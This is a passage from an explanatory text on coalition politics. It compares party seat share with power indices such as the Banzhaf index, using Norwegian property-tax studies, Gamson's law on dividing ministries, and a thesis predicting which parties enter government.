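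One possible explanation is that left and right fight over taxes as blocs, while a small party can win concessions on an issue that matters less to the others. The type of decision may also matter, because a majority votes yes or no on whether to have a property tax, while a budget can change by small amounts. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a tax rate can change by small amounts too.

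### Seats or the Banzhaf index?

Borge and Marcinko compare the two measures more directly. They study close seats in Norway from 2007 to 2015 and run the same analysis twice, once with the change in each party's seat share and once with the change in its normalised Banzhaf index. The outcome is the property tax on a standard house, which in 2015 averaged about 3,600 kroner in municipalities that taxed homes.

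The estimated tax rises by about 143 kroner if one percentage point of the seats moves from the Conservatives to the Socialist Left, and by about 65 kroner if one point of the Banzhaf index moves the same way. These estimates can't be compared point for point, because one seat can change the index by more than it changes seat share. In Vefsn, the disputed seat was worth 2.9 percentage points of the seats to Labour but 8.0 points of the index.

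The researchers conclude that their results hold whether they use seat share or the Banzhaf index. With both measures, the parties furthest to the left favour a high property tax. The significance of individual results varies, but neither measure consistently gives stronger results. In the main model, the Christian Democrats and the Conservatives both prefer a significantly lower tax than the Centre Party does when seat share is used. With the Banzhaf index, only the Conservatives differ significantly from the Centre Party, and only at the 10 per cent level. But in a version that follows each municipality over time, the Red Party's preference for a higher tax is significant with the index and not with seat share.

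This agreement is unsurprising, because a party that wins a seat usually gains on both measures. A sharper test would look at parties whose power changes while their seats stay the same, such as the Progress, Conservative and Red parties in Vefsn. If pivotal status matters, policy should move towards such parties when they gain power. Borge and Marcinko's method leaves them out, because it counts a change in the index only for parties that are themselves close to winning or losing a seat.

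### Who gets the ministries?

The best-known evidence that a party's gains depend on its seat share comes from national governments. Gamson's law, which the sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961, implies that parties in a coalition government share the ministries in proportion to their seats.

Suppose three parties have 45, 40 and 15 of the 100 seats in a parliament. Any two can form a majority, so all three have equal power. If the second and third parties govern together, they would get 73 and 27 per cent of the ministries under Gamson's law, in proportion to their seats, but half each if ministries were divided according to power. Studies of actual coalitions mostly find that the division is roughly proportional to seats. Frechette and colleagues cite work by Paul Warwick and James Druckman, who still found a roughly proportional division after allowing for some ministries being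 more important than others.

Ireland's Labour Party is one exception. It had less than a seventh of the seats in parliament when it joined a government in 1973, but Samoilova notes in *Beyond Seat Share* (2026) that it received considerably more of the cabinet than expected from its number of seats. Still, the general pattern is a problem for the view that parties are rewarded only for being pivotal, and for bargaining models in which the party that proposes a government keeps a large bonus.

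Frechette and his co-authors object that most of these studies do not distinguish between a party's number of seats and its bargaining power. In many parliaments, both predict the same division of ministries. If four parties have 40, 20, 20 and 20 seats, the largest can govern with any one of the others, and the other three can govern together. This is the same game as [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. If bargaining gives each partner a share in proportion to these smallest whole-number weights, a coalition of the largest party and one other splits the ministries two to one. Gamson's law predicts the same split. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only in parliaments like the one with 45, 40 and 15 seats, where the predictions differ.

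Large parties also get the first chance to form a government more often. The simulated elections in the previous section showed that this alone can make payments rise with votes, even when votes don't affect what a partner is offered. This weakens the statistical case for Gamson's law, but it doesn't explain why the split in so many real coalitions is close to proportional.

Gamson's law is compatible with pivotal status having value, because it describes how coalition partners divide the ministries, not which parties become partners. Gamson expected parties to form the winning coalition with the fewest seats. In the parliament with 45, 40 and 15 seats, that is the coalition of the two smaller parties. The smallest party then has 27 per cent of the ministries with 15 per cent of the seats in parliament. Its share of the ministries matches its share of the coalition's 55 seats, but it gets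 into government because its few seats are enough to complete a majority.

### Who gets into government?

Samoilova's master's thesis at the University of Tartu tests whether power indices help predict which parties enter government. It covers 626 elections in 37 parliamentary democracies between 1945 and 2023. Each of its 4,939 observations is one party in one election. It leaves out elections where one party won a majority, since the result would be obvious.

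The thesis starts with a model that predicts a party's chance of entering government from its seat share alone, then adds one power index at a time and checks whether the predictions improve. It does this for two outcomes, joining the first cabinet after the election and joining any cabinet before the next one. The four indices are the Banzhaf index, the Shapley–Shubik index, the Public Good index (also called the Holler–Packel index) and the Deegan–Packel index. Like the Public Good index, the Deegan–Packel index counts only minimal winning coalitions, but it divides the credit for each one equally among its members.

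Adding the Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index improves the predictions for both outcomes on all four of Samoilova's criteria. The two indices based on minimal winning coalitions do not consistently improve the predictions. Samoilova argues that this is because these indices rule out governments with more parties than they need, which are common in practice.

Three of the four criteria, McFadden's pseudo-R², the likelihood-ratio test and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), overlap because they compare how well the same two models fit the data. The pseudo-R² cannot fall when a model gains a variable, so a rise in it means little by itself. The BIC is stricter because it penalises extra variables. With 4,939 observations, one more variable improves the BIC only if the likelihood-ratio statistic is above 8.5. This would happen by chance less than once in 250 times if the observations were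 independent, but they are not fully independent because parties in the same parliament compete for places in the same government. The fourth criterion, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen party that entered government above one that did not.

These results suggest that the two indices contain information that seat share misses. They do not show that an index could replace seat share, because the improved models include both. The extra information also may not be about being pivotal. The Banzhaf index often gives the largest party much more than its share of the seats, as it does for Labour in Vefsn. If the largest party usually gets the first chance to form a government, the index could improve the predictions for that reason alone. A model that also included a variable for being the largest party would test this better.

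Samoilova's opening example shows another limit of the indices. The New Flemish Alliance became the largest party in Belgium's parliament in 2010 with less than a fifth of the seats, but other parties formed a government without it after 541 days of negotiations. The thesis presents this as a failure of seat share to measure power, but the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices would not have ranked any other party higher either, because they never rank a larger party below a smaller one. Like seat share, they ignore which parties are willing to govern together.
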